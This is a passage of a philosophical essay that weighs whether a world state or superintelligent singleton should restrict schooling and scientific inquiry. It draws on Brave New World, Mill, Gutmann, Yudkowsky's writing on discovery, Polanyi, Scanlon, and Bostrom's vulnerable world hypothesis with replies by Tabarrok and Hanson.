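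Britain refused, telling Parliament that it fully sympathized with the declaration's intention but couldn't carry out its measures (Hansard, 1936). The country had more than 300 partly independent local education authorities, and neither they nor the national Board of Education published textbooks. Following the declaration's procedure would have required the government to extend its control over schools, which teachers and local authorities would have disliked as much as the Board did. When a member of parliament asked again shortly before the war, the government referred him to its earlier answer (Hansard, 1939).

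This was a convenient excuse, but it was a sound objection too. A government that can remove prejudice from every classroom can also introduce it by the same means. Most other governments kept control by doing very little. According to *Creating the "International Mind"* (2016), they added some lessons about the League and ignored its broader plans. The League was too weak to make them do more, so its members did not have to rely on its good judgment as a singleton's subjects would.

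### The World Controller's argument

*Brave New World* (Huxley, 1932) depicts a world state that has complete control over education and uses it without reluctance. Factories grow children in bottles and fit each one for a caste, and loudspeakers repeat moral slogans to them as they sleep. The same method failed to teach science. One boy could recite that the Nile is the longest river in Africa but didn't know the answer when asked which river was the longest.

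In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, reads a biology paper that treats the idea of purpose mathematically. He finds it brilliant, but he forbids its publication and considers sending its author to an island. He fears that intelligent readers might stop believing that happiness is the highest good and decide that life is for something else, such as enlarging knowledge, though he thinks they would quite possibly be right.

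Mond later defends such decisions to three troublesome visitors. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can't be happy, and civilization can't last, without a stable society.
2. A society is stable only while its members keep the beliefs and desires that suit their places in it.
3. Any discovery in pure science might change those beliefs and desires, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will.
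4. So the rulers must confine scientists to immediate practical problems.

He has some evidence. The world began to control science after a nine-year war with anthrax bombs, when people would have given up almost anything for a quiet life. The Controllers have also run experiments. In one, they filled Cyprus with 22,000 members of the highest caste and left them to govern themselves. Nobody wanted the dull jobs, and within six years a civil war had killed 19,000 of the 22,000. In another, they cut the working day in Ireland to four hours, and people became restless and took more of the state's drug, soma.

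The first premise is plausible if stability means the absence of war and famine, and the third may well be true. The second is the weakest, because none of the evidence supports it as a claim about societies in general. The war is a reason to control anthrax, which is close to Bostrom's argument about weapons, but it is not a reason for suppressing a paper about purpose, which can't kill anyone. The Cyprus colonists had learned from infancy that other castes existed to do the dull jobs, so their failure shows only that people govern themselves badly when the state has made them unfit to do it.

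The paper is similarly dangerous because Mond's subjects have never had to live with a serious disagreement about what life is for. In most real countries people disagree about this constantly, and a philosopher who publishes a new theory of purpose usually gets little attention. So the second premise becomes true only after the rulers have acted on it for a few generations.

Mond could answer that he inherited this society and can't safely lift the restrictions overnight, but that would justify lifting them gradually, starting with the castes best able to cope, and he has no plan to do so. His case for the restrictions also assumes that the rulers already know enough to deal with whatever happens next. He compares his science to a cookbook that nobody may add to without the head cook's permission. If a new disease attacked the bottled embryos, his scientists might have no treatment for it,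 and few of them would know how to develop one.

### Mill, Lewis and Gutmann

John Stuart Mill's objection to state education applies even to a gentle ruler. In *On Liberty* (1859), he called a general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". He argued that the mold would suit whoever dominated the government, whether a king, a priesthood or the majority. If the state ran schools at all, he thought they should be one experiment among many competing ones.

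Mill still wanted the state to ensure that children learned. Parents would choose the school, the government would help those who couldn't afford the fees, and public examiners would test every child, starting with reading. A father whose child failed might have to pay a moderate fine. To keep the examiners from controlling opinion, Mill limited the higher examinations to facts and established science. On religion and politics, examiners could ask only which opinions people hold, who has held them and on what grounds. Students could then pass an examination on Christianity or atheism without believing in it.

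Under a singleton, examiners would have more influence than schools over what students learn. Even ten thousand independent schools will teach much the same thing if one office sets the examination and decides what counts as an established fact. To keep teaching varied, Mill's plan would need several examining bodies, and universities and employers willing to accept any of them.

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, including people not yet born. Each generation shapes the next, but only to a limited extent, because parents and teachers are clumsy and children resist. Lewis feared that a state with a reliable science of conditioning would remove this limit, so that one generation, or a few people in it, could decide what all their descendants would value.

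In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis distinguished two kinds of teacher. The older kind passes on standards that bind the teacher too, as grown birds teach young ones to fly. The newer kind resembles a poultry keeper, who raises the birds for purposes they know nothing about. Mustapha Mond, the World Controller in *Brave New World*, differs from an ordinary strict schoolmaster in this way, because he keeps forbidden books in his safe and explains that since he makes the laws, he may break them. Plato's rulers are harder to classify, because they would ideally believe the founding myth themselves and would live more austerely than anyone they governed.

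A sincere teacher who obeys every rule she teaches may still be wrong, and may still punish pupils who ask questions. Lewis also thought that conditioners who had stepped outside traditional morality would have only their own impulses to guide them. Someone who thinks people can reason their way to new values will find this unconvincing, but Lewis's point about power doesn't depend on that claim. If the first generation of a world state fixed everyone's values, later generations would have no way to refuse, however good the first generation's reasons were.

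The political philosopher Amy Gutmann offers a more usable rule in *Democratic Education* (1987). She accepts that a society has to pass on its values and institutions, and that schools may deliberately shape character. They may teach honesty, toleration and mutual respect, partly because people can't reason together without them. But her principle of nonrepression forbids the state and any group within it from using education to restrict rational deliberation about different ideas of the good life and the good society. A majority vote does not override this principle, because repressing deliberation damages later votes.

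Gutmann's principle and Mill's can conflict. Mill would leave most schools to private groups, and some of them would teach children that all other ways of life are wicked and not worth examining. Gutmann's principle also forbids this, so it gives a world government a reason to inspect the schools of a small religious community. The community might reply that the inspectors threaten variety more than its school does. This is a reasonable objection, because a bad inspectorate would affect all children rather than the few hundred at a bad local school.

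### Where teaching becomes restriction

A pupil with three history lessons a week, 36 weeks a year, for ten years gets 1,080 lessons. If they covered the five thousand years of written history evenly, each lesson would have to cover nearly five years of world events. Someone has to choose what to teach, and the choice matters because changing a textbook can change what pupils believe. A definition of restriction that included every omission would be too broad, because it would apply to all teachers.

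The difference between selecting material and restricting pupils lies in how a school responds when a pupil asks about something it left out. Suppose a pupil whose textbook omits the biologist's discovery asks whether the frog fungus could infect other animals. If her teacher may answer or send her to the library, the school has only selected what to teach. A school using the same book is restricting her if the teacher has instructions to change the subject or report the question.

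A teacher may reasonably postpone the details of a massacre until pupils are old enough to understand them. The postponement becomes a restriction if it never ends, or if it ends only for people the rulers have chosen, as Plato proposed for the study of dialectic.

Gutmann's principle protects deliberation about how to live and how to govern, so it can guide what schools teach about dangerous subjects. Under it, a school may omit the formula for nerve gas, but not the fact that the government keeps the formula secret, because future voters will have to decide whether it should stay secret.

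Loyalty to the world state is the most difficult subject. If world government had prevented wars, a school could honestly teach that. But a pupil who heard only this couldn't judge whether the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. Hobbes would have thought it seditious to ask pupils what reasons people have given for dissolving the world state. Under Mill's rules, an examiner could ask sixteen-year-olds that question and give full marks for a good answer, whether or not the pupil agreed with those reasons.

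## Leaving science untaught so that people can discover it

Plato and Hobbes wanted to restrict teaching for the sake of the state. A singleton might also leave a subject untaught for the pupil's own sake. Once a student has read a proof, she can never discover it for herself, so a teacher who explains it deprives her of that experience.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom calls this kind of risk a spoiler hazard, which he defines as the risk that people will learn the truth too early and lose fun that depends on suspense. When Bostrom's father missed an important soccer match because of work, he would avoid the news until he could watch the repeat. But Bostrom's grandfather had seen the match live and could never resist dropping hints, so Bostrom's father guessed who had won. *What are information hazards*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses spoilers, which kill nobody and harm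 only the person who hears them, to illustrate how mundane an information hazard can be.

The loss may be more than disappointment. Bostrom distinguishes information that makes people unhappy from information that makes their lives worse in itself, however they feel about it. A student might enjoy reading a theorem in a book and still have missed something worth having by not discovering it herself. But the same distinction can also support telling the student. Bostrom imagines a dying woman whose son has just been killed in a war. The news would cause her agony, but on some theories of well-being her life goes worse if she dies without knowing something so central to it.

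### Secret science

Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined hiding science from the public years before he invented dath ilan, and for a more cheerful reason. In *To Spread Science, Keep It Secret* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he argues that people value what is scarce, and value information most when they think it is secret. Because anyone can learn physics at a library, he says, people assume it can't be important, and some join cults instead. He imagines robed gurus guarding the theory of natural selection. A newcomer would pay $2,000 and sacrifice an ox before seeing the fossils, and would then find the theory brilliant and laugh at anyone who offered a rival theory.

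Yudkowsky meant this as a provocation. He says he isn't seriously proposing to undo five hundred years of openness, "At least, not at the moment", because efficiency still matters, especially in medical research. He wants readers to value science as highly as they would if it were secret. But his reason for keeping science open would no longer apply under a singleton that had already cured every disease.

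Several readers doubted his psychology. One pointed out that people give Bibles away and the public still values their contents. Another said that British teenagers were abandoning science for media studies, which is no more secret than physics. A third thought that cults attract members because their secrets are easy to learn, while advanced mathematics is hard. A working scientist objected that researchers depend on public criticism to find their mistakes, and that walls and rituals would hinder that criticism.

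Even if secrecy attracted more students, it wouldn't necessarily let them discover anything. A newcomer who pays $2,000 and is then told the answer has lost the chance to discover it, just like someone who read it in a textbook. Yudkowsky partly addresses this by suggesting that students might have to put together some of the evidence themselves before advancing. But then the benefit comes from the exercise, which a school could set without hiding the textbooks.

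### A world without textbooks

*Eutopia is Scary* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues that a truly better future would shock us, much as our world would shock Benjamin Franklin. As an experiment, Yudkowsky tried to invent a better world in which he would feel out of place. It has no textbooks, and talking about science in public is as rude as giving away the ending of a film to someone on the way to see it. This offended him, because he had always thought of science as humanity's public knowledge. He still found the world so attractive that he began to wonder whether getting rid of textbooks might really be a good idea. But he was designing a setting for fiction, and he warns that an idea isn't right just because it is shocking.

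He turned the experiment into a writing exercise in *Building Weirdtopia* (Yudkowsky, 2009). The writer takes a subject and describes a utopia, a dystopia and a "weirdtopia", which should be strange but arguably better than the utopia. His worked example is the public understanding of science:

- In the utopia, everyone over the age of nine understands evolution and Newtonian physics, and great scientists are as famous as rock stars.
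- In the dystopia, people find science boring or possibly treasonous, and the government bans stem cell research.
- In the weirdtopia, people keep science secret so as not to spoil the surprises. A stranger may know only the basics, but has personally done revolutionary work on them, "just like you".

He adds that the two of you unfortunately can't compare notes. He also says that some ideas this method produces aren't good, and that being correct sometimes matters more than being original.

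For some people, sharing a discovery is much of the point of making it. One reader of the post replied that they sought knowledge in order to share it later. The physicist Richard Feynman said something similar in an interview that the blog Farnam Street quotes in *The Joy of Finding Things Out*. He didn't care about honors because he had already been rewarded by the pleasure of finding something out and by seeing other people use it. In the weirdtopia he would still have the pleasure of finding things out, but hardly anyone could use his work.

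Another reader noticed that online games already work a little like the weirdtopia. Their worlds follow consistent rules that the designers don't reveal, and players who want spoilers have to look for them. The reader asked why anyone would do this with real physics when designers could invent laws that are more fun to discover. An invented world would give students plenty to discover without withholding useful knowledge from anyone, but it wouldn't satisfy a student who wants to know why the real stars shine.

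### Whether other people's knowledge spoils a discovery

Yudkowsky made a good argument against secrecy a week before he wrote about the gurus. *Joy in Discovery* (Yudkowsky, 2008) asks why a discovery should be worth less because someone else already knows the answer. If only the first discoverer can feel the joy, each truth can delight one person per civilization, and Newton used up a large share of the fun in physics. Yudkowsky also thinks the universe is so large that someone has probably answered every answerable question. He concludes that the joy must be personal, because a question is a mystery to you if you don't know the answer. He accepts that each truth can be new to a civilization only once.

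If he is right, a student can discover a theorem even when the library has ten copies of the proof. One reader objected that a distant alien can't tell you the answer, whereas a neighbor can. That is a real difference, but it only shows that the student needs her neighbors to keep quiet when she asks them to, not that she needs them to be ignorant.

### An AI that sets the rules and withdraws

A superintelligent singleton could spoil far more discoveries than another person could. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky considers how such an AI could help people without taking over their lives. He argues that help can do harm if the helper controls the outcome so tightly that a person's own choices stop affecting it, or if people become so sure of being helped that they stop trying.

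To illustrate the loss of control, he imagines an AI that wants somebody to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750, so it gives him the missing $250. He seems to have earned 99.975 percent of the money himself. But if the AI would have made up any shortfall, and he earns w dollars, he ends up with

max(1,000,000, w)

This comes to $1,000,000 whether he works hard or stays in bed. If the AI had instead given everyone a flat $1,000,000, every dollar he earned would make him a dollar richer. The flat gift is 4,000 times as large, but it leaves him with more control over his life.

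An AI tutor could make the same mistake. Suppose it decides that every student will prove a certain theorem by Friday, and gives each exactly as many hints as that takes. A student might feel proud of her proof, but she would have had one by Friday however little she thought. If the tutor instead followed a fixed rule, such as one hint a day for anyone who asks, whether she proved the theorem by Friday would depend much more on her.

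Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could give people a world with improved rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand and use for their own purposes. People would pray to a god who intervened, but they would no more pray to these rules than they do to gravity. He presents this as a minimum that any other solution should match. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagines a beneficial superintelligence that sets up the better rules, fades into the background, and vanishes when nobody needs it.

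None of this requires the AI to hide what it knows. An AI that kept every theorem from every student would be controlling their education very tightly. Yudkowsky also thinks that one's own effort matters only in some cases. He says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI found the cure.

People also differ in how much they want to struggle. In a conversation quoted under the LessWrong post *Local Ordinances of Fun*, one friend likes the idea of living by her own strength because she finds a lack of skill demoralizing. Her friend Alicorn doesn't find the idea appealing, and has no wish to stop anyone from living that way but objects to enforcing it.

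A reader of *Eutopia is Scary* suggested that a benevolent singleton might cripple every form of transport faster than a horse or bicycle, so that distant lands would feel distant again. Some travelers might enjoy this, but it would be terrible for someone whose mother was dying 500 miles away. Banning textbooks has the same fault, because everyone would give up something useful so that some people could have an experience they value.

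### When machines already know the answers

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do if the development of superintelligence went well. Machines would make human labor obsolete, and the world would reach a condition he calls "post-instrumentality", in which nothing depends on human effort. In a review of the book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) points out that besides ending work and scarcity, this would affect people's personal projects. A student would have no practical need to study if a machine could put the knowledge in her head.

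Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of the book describes what might be left of science. Either machines have discovered everything worthwhile, or the remaining questions require a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way and an AI with a brain the size of Jupiter. People can still contemplate the answers, but nobody will ask them to help find them. The review also quotes a passage on how long different pleasures last. A person might exhaust what is interesting in Shakespeare after a few decades, but the 162,330th cup of tea, on a 200th birthday, may be as good as earlier ones. Discovery is more like Shakespeare, since each theorem can surprise a person only once.

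A singleton could respond by setting aside part of mathematics and forbidding its machines to explore it or to tell anyone what they found. Students would then have real mysteries to solve, which would be enough if the joy of discovery is personal, but wouldn't satisfy a student who wants to be useful. Civilization would need her theorem only because the singleton had forbidden the machines to look for it, and they could find it in a moment if anyone's life depended on it.

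### Textbooks as walkthroughs

One reader of *Eutopia is Scary* proposed keeping textbooks but treating them like video game walkthroughs, which players consult when they are stuck. The reader admitted that few students have the equipment to repeat the experiment that led Ernest Rutherford to the atomic nucleus. Mathematics would be easier to teach this way, because a teacher could set harder and harder problems and let students invent the methods.

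Yudkowsky asked in reply what would happen if he gave the reader a walkthrough for the rest of the reader's life and told him to look only when stuck. The reader said he was already stuck, so he would use it to sort out his job and finances and then lock it in a bank, though it might be worth searching it for "cure for cancer" first. Another reader said that being told where the mines are ruins a game of Minesweeper, but that people who live near an old war zone should certainly be told about real mines.

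Yudkowsky's question is about temptation, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on voluntary restraint. Temptation had stopped one reader of *Joy in Discovery* from enjoying adventure games. Players once struggled with a puzzle for weeks, but now the solutions are online, and he couldn't help looking them up when he became frustrated. A spoiler warning would not have helped him, because he needed something to block his access to the solutions. He could have chosen such a block for himself without stopping anyone else from looking.

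### One student and one theorem

A theorem behind the CT scanner shows that the form of the restriction matters a great deal. When an X-ray passes through a patient, the machine measures the total density of everything along its path. If you know this total for every straight line through a slice of the body, the theorem lets you calculate the density at every point in the slice. The mathematician Johann Radon published it in 1917. Allan Cormack, who shared the 1979 Nobel Prize in medicine for the scanner, didn't know about Radon's paper and had to work out a solution himself.

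Suppose a student would like to do what Cormack did. Her classmate would rather read the proof and move on to something else.

With an opt-in warning, the library puts the proof behind a page that names the problem. The student closes the page, but the classmate and the engineers go on to the proof, so patients lose nothing. The student does lose a little, because she learns from the page that the problem has a solution, and a friend may still blurt out the solution. If she doubts her willpower, she can ask the library to lock her out for a month.

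A social taboo would harm the classmate much more. No law forbids him to learn the theorem, but shops don't sell textbooks and polite people change the subject. His mother may explain it at home if she is a mathematician, but if he knows no mathematicians, he may never hear of it. He also has no official to appeal to, and the same would be true if the singleton were a moral code, which Bostrom counts as one.

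Patients would suffer as well, because each team of engineers would have to rediscover what other teams already knew. If a new scanner depended on 20 such results and each took three months to find again, the scanner would be delayed by five years. If it would have saved 1,000 lives a year, 5,000 more people would die because of the delay.

An enforced ban would protect the student from careless friends and her own impatience, but it would prevent the classmate from learning the theorem at all. The scanner would also spoil the discovery, since anyone who saw one would know that the problem has a solution. The singleton could make an exception for medicine, but it would have to know which theorems medicine would need. Hospitals didn't use Radon's theorem until more than fifty years after he published it in 1917, so an official at the time would have had no reason to exempt it.

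If machines did all the medical research, a ban would no longer harm patients, so Yudkowsky's stated reason for openness would no longer apply. The ban would still be hard to justify, because the student could get nearly everything she wants from a lock that applied only to her. Extending it to everyone would benefit her only slightly more, and her classmate would have to spend his life among machines he was not allowed to understand.

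## The case for leaving inquiry free

A student who wants to rediscover a theorem can ask the library to lock her out and leave everyone else alone. The dangers that worry Bostrom, Hobbes and the Keepers are larger, and nobody can avoid them by restricting only himself. Some philosophers and scientists would still leave inquiry free, for several separate reasons. John Stuart Mill's main argument, for example, would fail if the singleton never made mistakes, but T. M. Scanlon's would not.

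### Mill on silencing an opinion

In chapter 2 of *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a government that agrees completely with its people and silences an opinion only when they want it to. He denies that even this government has the right to do so. He says humanity would have no more right to silence one dissenter than the dissenter would have to silence humanity. In his view, silencing the dissenter also harms everyone else, including people not yet born, because they never hear the opinion.

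A suppressed opinion may be true. Anyone who suppresses it treats his own certainty as absolute certainty, which Mill calls assuming infallibility. Mill accepts that governments must act on beliefs that may be wrong, as they do when they collect taxes and fight wars, but he denies that this justifies banning opinions they think harmful. He argues that it is reasonable to act on a belief when other people have had every chance to refute it and have failed, and a ban removes that chance. A government may open a bridge because it believes the bridge is safe, but it has much less reason to trust that belief if engineers are forbidden to dispute it.

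Mill says that on any matter that isn't obvious, 99 people in 100 are incapable of judging. He thinks most human beliefs are sensible anyway because people can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. They need discussion as well as experience because few facts are clear without interpretation.

Mill rejects the argument that a ruler may ban an opinion because it is dangerous, whether or not it is true. He replies that people can be wrong about danger too, so they also need to discuss whether an opinion is harmful. His example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considers the wisest and gentlest of rulers. Marcus persecuted the Christians because he believed their religion would destroy the ties that held society together.

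Mill also rejects the idea that truth always survives persecution. He says the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He thinks truth's only advantage is that people tend to keep rediscovering it until one rediscovery happens to escape persecution. A singleton could make such escapes much rarer.

Mill thinks that more often the accepted opinion and the banned one each contain part of the truth. In the eighteenth century, nearly all educated people admired modern civilization, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau attacked it. Mill thinks Rousseau was further from the truth than they were but noticed things they had missed, such as the damage an artificial society does to people's characters.

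Even if the banned opinion is completely false, Mill thinks people benefit from having to answer it. Otherwise they forget the reasons for their own view, and eventually what it means. He wants students to hear objections from people who believe them, because teachers tend to present their opponents' case badly. If everyone comes to agree on something, he hopes teachers will find some substitute for real opponents.

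These arguments support free discussion of claims much better than they support free access to instructions. An official who hides working instructions for nerve gas doesn't think they are false, and the public doesn't need to read them to remember why murder is wrong. Mill's argument does apply to the official's claim that the instructions work and that hiding them will save lives. If he made that claim about instructions for a harmless pesticide, he would need somebody to correct him.

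### Polanyi on letting scientists choose their problems

In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) argues that scientists make faster progress when they choose their own problems than they could under anyone's direction.

Polanyi compares science to a giant jigsaw puzzle that many helpers must finish quickly. If each helper takes an equal share of the pieces and works alone, few of the pieces will fit together. If each gets a copy of the whole puzzle, the group will do little better than its best member. The helpers should work in sight of one another, so that whenever somebody places a piece, the others can look for the next one. If one person directed them all, they would achieve only what that person could work out. Scientists watch each other's progress by reading published results. He thinks that if they were isolated, they would soon use up their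 good problems and science would stop.

Polanyi took part in one attempt to direct research centrally. In 1945, a British government committee that funded universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to identify neglected subjects. Polanyi helped draw up the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. A year later, the Society sent the universities seven main recommendations. One committee had called for a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody mentioned this to Polanyi, who was a professor of chemistry at Manchester. This is a single episode, and he had opposed the plan from the start.

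Polanyi's argument against directing research was about pure science. Fehér explains that he distinguished pure science, the search for truth for its own sake, from applied science, which aims at something useful. The American atomic bomb project was directed research on a huge scale, and it worked, but Polanyi could reply that it applied discoveries that physicists had already made freely.

Polanyi recalled that in January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC radio program where somebody asked them what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, although the theory was forty years old. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. The story suggests that a censor in 1905 would not have known to stop Einstein, and also that scientists can't promise their work is harmless.

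Polanyi wrote, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." So his argument is strongest against a singleton that assigns problems to researchers, as the government does in Asimov's story. He accepts that a society might come to hate scientific progress and close whole branches of it, as the Soviet Union did with genetics. If a singleton banned one subject, scientists in other fields could still choose their own problems, though nobody would know which findings were missing.

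Polanyi thinks journals must reject cranks, and sometimes even a careful paper whose conclusion is too implausible. In 1947, the physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving an astonishing amount of energy to a metal wire. Physicists couldn't find a mistake, but they ignored the result, and Polanyi thinks they lost nothing by it. A singleton could ask why its own officials shouldn't reject papers too.

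Scientists judge one another. Each understands a small area and parts of the areas next to it, so their overlapping judgments cover all of science without giving anyone authority over the rest. A world licensing office would have authority over everyone. Thorpe (2009), in *Community and the Market in Michael Polanyi's Philosophy of Science*, finds an unresolved tension between Polanyi's two pictures of science, as a traditional community and as a marketplace of ideas. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings seriously but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate.

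### Popper and Deutsch on progress by criticism

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no number of successful predictions can prove a scientific theory, but that one failure can show it is wrong. Knowledge therefore grows when people make bold guesses and other people try to refute them. On this view, a singleton that keeps a theory among a few trusted experts excludes most of the people who might find a mistake in it.

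In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that nobody can predict scientifically what people will know in the future, since anyone who could work out tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. This is a serious problem for officials who must decide in advance which research is dangerous, but they can recognize some risks without predicting a discovery in detail. For example, they can know that trying to make a deadly germ more contagious is risky without knowing which mutation will do it.

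Popper applied the same idea to politics. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that philosophers should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage, rather than who should rule, as Plato had taught them to ask. He preferred small reforms because people can see what went wrong with them and undo them. A permanent worldwide ban on a subject is a large reform, and it would leave no region where the research continued with which to compare the results.

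The physicist David Deutsch developed Popper's view into a general optimism. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can do anything the laws of nature allow if they have the right knowledge, so all evils come from a lack of knowledge. New problems will always arise, and nobody can foresee most of them, so a society's best protection is the ability to learn quickly. A society that bans whatever it doesn't know to be safe assumes that its present way of life is safe, when an asteroid or a new disease may already be on its way.

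Deutsch accepts that nothing guarantees success. A deadly problem that people would need fifty years to solve will still kill them if it arrives in five. His argument therefore gives a reason to learn quickly about defenses, but it doesn't show that every discovery is worth making early.

### Scanlon on what a state may not do

The arguments so far depend on restriction having bad results. T. M. Scanlon's *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972) offers an argument that would apply even to a ruler who was always right. Scanlon starts from the idea that a government may claim only powers its citizens could accept while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Such citizens can't let the government decide for them what to believe or what reasons for acting are good.

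Scanlon concludes that two kinds of harm can never help to justify a legal restriction on speech. The first is that listeners will come to hold false beliefs. The second is that listeners will act harmfully, if the speech contributed only by convincing them that the act was worth doing. Hobbes's sovereign would break this rule by banning books that praise the killers of kings, as would Mustapha Mond by suppressing the biologist's theory of purpose.

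The rule does not protect every publication. Scanlon imagines a misanthropic inventor who finds a way to make nerve gas in a kitchen from gasoline, table salt and urine. Scanlon thinks it is obvious that the law may stop the inventor from printing the recipe on handbills, just as it may stop him from handing out samples of the gas. The recipe gives the means to people who already want to kill, but doesn't persuade anyone that killing is a good idea. The biologist's report on her frog fungus might also be unprotected if it contained enough detail to help an attacker.

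Scanlon later doubted his own rule. In *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979), he worried that it would prevent a government from protecting people against deceptive advertising, which harms them by giving them false beliefs. He came to treat autonomy as an important interest to weigh against others. He still thought governments were too eager to suppress political speech to be trusted with a general power over it.

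Under the 1972 rule, a singleton could not justify banning a pamphlet on the ground that it would persuade people to commit a massacre. Once autonomy is weighed against harm, a large enough catastrophe might outweigh it, and the argument again depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether the ban would prevent it.

### Tabarrok on technological antidotes

In his essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a reply to Bostrom, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that faster research may be the safest response even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

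His main premise is that one technology can make another safe. Surveillance might protect people from an engineered germ, but so might cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems. He assumes that every black ball in Bostrom's urn has at least one antidote, and that a civilization that had invented everything would be safe. On these assumptions, the danger is that a black ball is drawn before its antidote.

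Tabarrok argues that it helps to draw many balls at once. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one at a time, the black ball comes first half the time. If they draw k at a time, with k dividing evenly into 100, the chance that the black ball comes strictly first is

½ × (1 − (k − 1)/99)

This is about 45 percent when k is 10 and 25 percent when k is 50. So drawing several at once helps only modestly unless people can invent a large share of everything at the same time.

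Faster research could also help if civilization can survive for a while after drawing a black ball. Suppose a weapon would arrive in 10 years and its antidote in 20. If all research went twice as fast, they would arrive in 5 and 10 years, so the dangerous period would shrink from 10 years to 5. If the weapon had a 20 percent chance of destroying civilization in each year of that period, the chance of surviving until the antidote would rise from about 11 to 33 percent. But some parts of a defense, such as building vaccine factories, may not speed up when research does.

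Tabarrok thinks antidotes must exist partly because dangerous inventions are so rare. He suggests there is at most about one civilization-destroying invention for every 500 million beneficial ones. That ratio would leave many possible antidotes, but it doesn't show that any of them would stop a particular weapon. Past inventions are also a poor guide to later ones if the later ones are more powerful.

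Tabarrok's simplest example has an urn with only two balls, one deadly and one that protects against it. A civilization that draws neither survives until a natural disaster destroys it. One that draws them in turn has an even chance of dying or of surviving indefinitely. Tabarrok points out that drawing gives a civilization a longer expected future if the survivors last long enough. At these odds, they must last more than twice as long as the civilization that draws neither. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive might still refuse to risk their lives at those odds.

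Regulation could also delay defenses against dangerous technologies. A rule against altering germs might stop an attacker, but it might also stop someone developing a vaccine. Tabarrok uses Bostrom's own example, laser isotope separation. If an international body banned it, companies that wanted cheap fuel for power stations would obey, while countries such as North Korea might not. The ban would then remove most of the peaceful uses and few of the military ones. A singleton would have no disobedient countries, but criminals would still be harder for it to stop than companies.

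### The danger from a world state

Tabarrok also argues that the remedy could itself be a catastrophe. He points out that states and their wars caused the worst human-made disasters so far. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. Much of the population might resent a world government that monitored everyone, and he thinks such a government would be tempted to kill dissenters and blame unpopular groups for its failures.

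He also expects such a government to hold back harmless research. New industries make new people rich, and those people then want political influence, as European merchants did when they challenged the landowners. A government that wants to stay in power for centuries might prefer that nothing change. But it would have good reasons to develop dangerous technology for itself, including nuclear weapons to use against rebels and AI to watch everybody.

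These incentives are plausible, and they apply most clearly to the total surveillance that Tabarrok attacks. They apply less to a singleton that leaves most of life alone and enforces a short list of bans. Even then, it is hard to dismiss his claim that the power to solve a problem doesn't guarantee the will to solve it. Many governments still subsidize fossil fuels within their own borders, though they could easily stop.

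The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, complains that Bostrom looked for new reasons to want more government without looking equally hard for new reasons to fear it. Hanson also doubts that technology is gradually making small groups more destructive, because nobody has shown him data showing this trend. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who used a standard index of lethality and found assault rifles and nuclear bombs about equally lethal per dollar. A reader of Hanson's post replied that this comparison doesn't account for theft, since a thief doesn't pay for the bomb.

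The missing trend is a good reason to doubt claims that the danger is already growing. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns a technology that nobody has discovered yet. If nuclear weapons had been easy to make, data from before their discovery would have looked reassuring too.

Hanson cites the lawyers' saying that bad cases make bad law. A policy designed around an extreme and unlikely disaster may work badly the rest of the time, and other extreme scenarios count against such a policy. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he suggests that a world government might slowly decay. Large computer programs and legal codes become so tangled that each change makes the next one harder. Older companies grow more slowly, and industries with only a few companies tend to invent less. Engineers can eventually replace an old program and customers can leave an old company, but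 a decayed world government would have no competitor to replace it.

These are analogies, and Hanson presents the matter as an open question. He later also worried about the opposite problem, in *Beware Competent World Govt*, which considers a world government run by "futarchy", his proposal that people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies. If the government's goal were to preserve itself as long as possible while keeping its residents content, it might succeed, and prevent any rival from arising while civilization shrank toward extinction. Such a government would have little use for disruptive research. Bryan Caplan, in the Econlib post on stable totalitarianism, likewise concludes that the great political danger is movement toward world government.

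### A mistake that nobody survives

Mill thought people could rely on their judgment because they can discover and correct their mistakes. This assumes they survive them. If a discovery lets one person destroy civilization, nobody will be left to learn from it. Popper's method of guesses and refutations has the same problem, because it works well only when a wrong guess doesn't kill the people who made it.

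In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) describes a planet whose air is mostly carbon dioxide, so ordinary fires can't burn. Grains of magnesium with a thin protective coating cover much of its surface. Its inhabitants have never seen a large fire. But magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so an intense spark and a little oxygen could start a fire that spread across the land. Nobody would suspect the danger without knowing a great deal of chemistry, and anyone who knew the chemistry could start the fire easily.

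On that planet, ignorance is the main thing keeping everyone safe. Open debate would not help if it led a skeptic to test the idea with a spark. Nielsen, a scientist, long believed that people should pursue basic research aggressively and restrict only harmful applications. The vulnerable world hypothesis has made him doubt that this principle should hold forever, though he wants any replacement to keep most of the benefits of a liberal society.

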